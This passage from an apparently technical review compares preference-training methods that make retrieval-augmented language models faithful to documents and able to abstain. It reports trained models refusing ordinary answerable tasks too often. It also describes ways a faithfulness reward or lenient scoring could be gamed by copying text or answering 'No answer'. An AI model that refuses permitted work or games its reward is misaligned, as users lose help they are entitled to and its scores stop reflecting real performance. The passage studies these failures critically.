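| No training | 65.8 | 76.4 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 81.8 |
| SSFO | 79.7 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 87.5 |

The smallest model gained the most, but the 72-billion-parameter model still gained almost six points. On MemoTrap, that model improved by only 0.4 points.

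Some of the improvement may come from copying. The score counts an output as correct if any part of it matches the expected answer, so a longer quotation has more chances to match. In one example that Tang, Wang and colleagues present as a success, the question asks for another common name for cultural imperialism. The trained model copied most of the passage's definition, which is faithful to the text but does not give the name.

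### When the model's memory is right

*RPO* starts from the opposite concern, that models trust retrieved text too much. Its authors make three arguments against using ordinary DPO to fix this:

- DPO penalises drift from the starting model. If that model already favours retrieved text, the penalty helps to preserve the bias.
- The remembered answer comes from a prompt without documents and the other answer from a prompt with them. The two rewards then contain different values of $Z$, the normalising number in DPO's derivation, which no longer cancel.
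- A developer can treat both answers as replies to the prompt with documents, but the remembered answer may be so unlikely there that training cannot make it the preferred one.

The second argument applies only if the loss scores the two answers under different prompts. $Z$ cancels whenever the loss uses the same prompt for both, whichever prompt produced them. SSFO's loss scores both answers under one prompt, and so does RPO's own.

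The difficulty raised in the third argument is real but overstated. Suppose that, with the documents in the prompt, the log-probability is -5 for the answer in the documents and -25 for the answer the model remembers. If training could change each by at most 5, the answer in the documents would remain more likely. RPO's proof assumes a limit of this kind, but DPO has no fixed limit, and a small $\beta$ allows large changes.

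RPO's choice of training data may matter more than these arguments. The researchers had the model answer each question with and without documents, and kept only questions where exactly one answer was right. The right answer became the chosen one in each preference pair, so the pairs include cases where the model should trust its memory. On PopQA, a set of questions about individual people and things, retrieval was right and Llama 2 7B's memory was wrong for 42.3% of questions, and the reverse was true for 6.4%. A model trained to always follow the documents would be right in 87% of these conflicts and wrong in the other 13%, where its memory was right.

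RPO's loss adds a term for the retrieved documents $D$, which contain $|D|$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(m \pm \frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(D \mid q)}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin. The sign is plus when the chosen answer comes from the documents and minus when it comes from the model's memory. Training therefore raises the probability of helpful documents given the question and lowers that of misleading ones, which teaches the model to estimate relevance. The term is small, adding 0.05 to the margin if the document tokens' log-probabilities rise by 0.5 on average and $\beta$ is 0.1.

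The researchers also removed parts of the method in turn. The table shows accuracy for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 91.6 |
| SFT | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 94.6 |
| SFT, then DPO without the retrieval term | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 96.3 |
| SFT, then full RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 97.3 |

Ordinary DPO improved on SFT in three of the four tests. The retrieval term added another 1.0 to 5.9 points, more than expected for such a small term, but some of the difference could be chance because the runs were not repeated.

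RPO and Context-DPO report opposite biases partly because their documents differ. RPO used ordinary search results, which models tend to trust, while Context-DPO used edited text that contradicted famous facts. A developer should therefore measure which way a model errs on the real documents before choosing preference pairs to correct the error.

### Learning to abstain

When the documents lack the answer, SFT can train the model to reply "No answer", and DPO can train it to prefer that reply to a guess. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using a method called Trust-Align. Its 19,000 preference pairs come from three sets of questions and combine relevant and irrelevant passages. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers, with citations, from claims known to be correct. For unanswerable questions, the chosen answer was a standard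 apology. The rejected answers were the worst mistakes of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, such as answering an unanswerable question, refusing an answerable one or citing the wrong passage.

They trained nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on three sets of questions, giving 27 comparisons of DPO with SFT. The refusal score averages two F1 scores, one for refusing when the passages lack the answer and one for answering when they contain it. The averages below come from their published results.

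| Score | Comparisons in which DPO was higher | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers | 18 of 27 | +2.3 |
| Refusals | 17 of 27 | +0.6 |
| Citations | 25 of 27 | +4.8 |
| Average of the three | 26 of 27 | +2.6 |

DPO's advantage was mainly in citations. For refusals there was little difference, and SFT was better on all three tests for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. This makes sense, because one standard apology is easy to imitate and training against a rejected guess adds little. Song, Sim and colleagues label the SFT models "only SFT", which suggests that the DPO models went through SFT first and so had more training.

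DPO also made Llama 3 8B refuse too often. On the test where 64% of questions were answerable, the model answered 69% of all questions after SFT but only 56% after DPO. Leaving unanswerable questions out of the training data was much worse, because the DPO model then answered every question.

Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse other tasks. Tang, Wang and colleagues asked the released Trust-Align version of Llama 3 8B to classify a short text about a New York politician. Its response was an apology for not finding an answer in the search results. On FollowBench, which measures how many successive difficulty levels of instructions a model can follow, it scored 0.12, compared with 2.54 for the model without Trust-Align training. A developer should therefore include ordinary tasks and many answerable questions in the training data.

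### Ranking abstention above a guess

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, studied abstention in law, where a confident but unsupported answer can be harmful. They used 100 expert questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with six sets of ten passages, three that included the supporting passage and three that did not. Four models answered each question with each set, which gave 3,600 pairs of answers to compare.

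If the supporting passage was missing, abstaining beat any attempt to answer. If it was present, the researchers ranked answers first by whether they attempted the question, then by faithfulness, correctness and completeness. The first difference decided the comparison, and they discarded ties. This left 1,220 pairs:

| What decided the preference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answering instead of refusing needlessly | 610 |
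| Abstaining instead of answering without support | 347 |
| Faithfulness | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

More than three quarters of the pairs therefore concern whether to answer. When the supporting passage is present, the ranking places any answer, even a wrong one, above abstaining. For example, with the 1932 chunk in the prompt, "The bridge opened in 1923" would rank above "No answer". In law it might be safer to discard or reverse such pairs.

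Length was another problem. When abstaining was preferred, the chosen answers averaged 12 tokens and the rejected ones 104. Using Ministral 8B to lengthen the short answers greatly improved the results. But for answerable questions, the rewriting prompt replaced needless refusals with confident answers from general knowledge. Those rewritten pairs no longer penalise needless refusal, and because the test pairs were rewritten the same way, a model that always preferred refusals could score well on them.

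Franzone, Noël and colleagues compared SFT with DPO on the same data, which also included 1,600 general pairs. Each score is the percentage of test pairs in which Ministral 8B gave the preferred answer the higher probability.

| Test | No training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pairs | 56.8 | 60.3 | 72.7 |
| Rewritten legal pairs | 56.4 | 58.3 | 91.7 |

These results favour DPO for training a model to judge answers. They are weaker evidence about writing answers, because DPO directly trains the difference in probability that the test measures, and Franzone and colleagues did not evaluate generated answers. The general pairs are the more convincing test because they still include needless refusals. After DPO, the model ranked 78% of pairs correctly when it should prefer abstaining, up from 30%, and 93% when it should prefer answering, up from 74%.

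### Scoring faithfulness during training

SSFO assumes that an answer written with documents is more faithful than one written without them, which is sometimes false. REFO, which has some of the same authors, checks this with a small model that scores how well the documents support each answer. It works in five rounds, each with 1,000 new questions:

1. The model answers with and without the documents, as in SSFO. REFO keeps a pair only if the first answer's score is sufficiently higher, then trains with DPO.
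2. The updated model and its previous version both answer with the documents. The new answer is the chosen one if it scores sufficiently higher, and DPO training continues.
3. The second step can repeat once, and the improved model starts the next round.

The second step compares two answers that both used the documents, so the model cannot succeed just by learning what answers from memory look like. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contain the expected answer on NQ-Swap's altered passages and on the originals.

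| Model | Passages | No training | Context-DPO | SSFO | REFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Altered | 73.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| | Original | 80.2 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Altered | 79.4 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| | Original | 82.3 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 86.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Altered | 67.8 | 79.6 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| | Original | 79.1 | 80.7 | 87.5 | 91.9 |

REFO scored highest throughout, though its lead over SSFO on altered passages was small for Qwen and Mistral. REFO also used more questions, and its test answers were generated with less randomness. Both papers report identical scores for the untrained models despite the difference in randomness, so the comparison between the methods may not be exact.

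Removing REFO's second step lowered the final scores for Llama and Mistral. Removing the scoring model, which also removes the second step, made progress slower and less stable for Llama and Qwen. Filtering by score seemed to hurt Mistral's performance, and Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that a strict threshold left too little data. They did not compare REFO with SFT.

Reinforcement learning can use such a score more directly, as a reward for every new answer. Training then penalises the model's current mistakes, whereas stored pairs may keep penalising mistakes it no longer makes. Evidence for an added benefit is still limited. The evidence reward that Lee, Jo and colleagues tested improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by only about two points, and they did not run DPO for comparison.

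A reward for faithfulness alone would also be easy to exploit. A model could score well by copying a sentence from the railway article or by replying "No answer" to the question about the bridge, since neither response makes an unsupported claim. The reward would need to depend on whether the answer is correct, and to credit abstention only when the documents lack the answer. Even then, training would need to include some questions with false documents to teach the model when to doubt the text.
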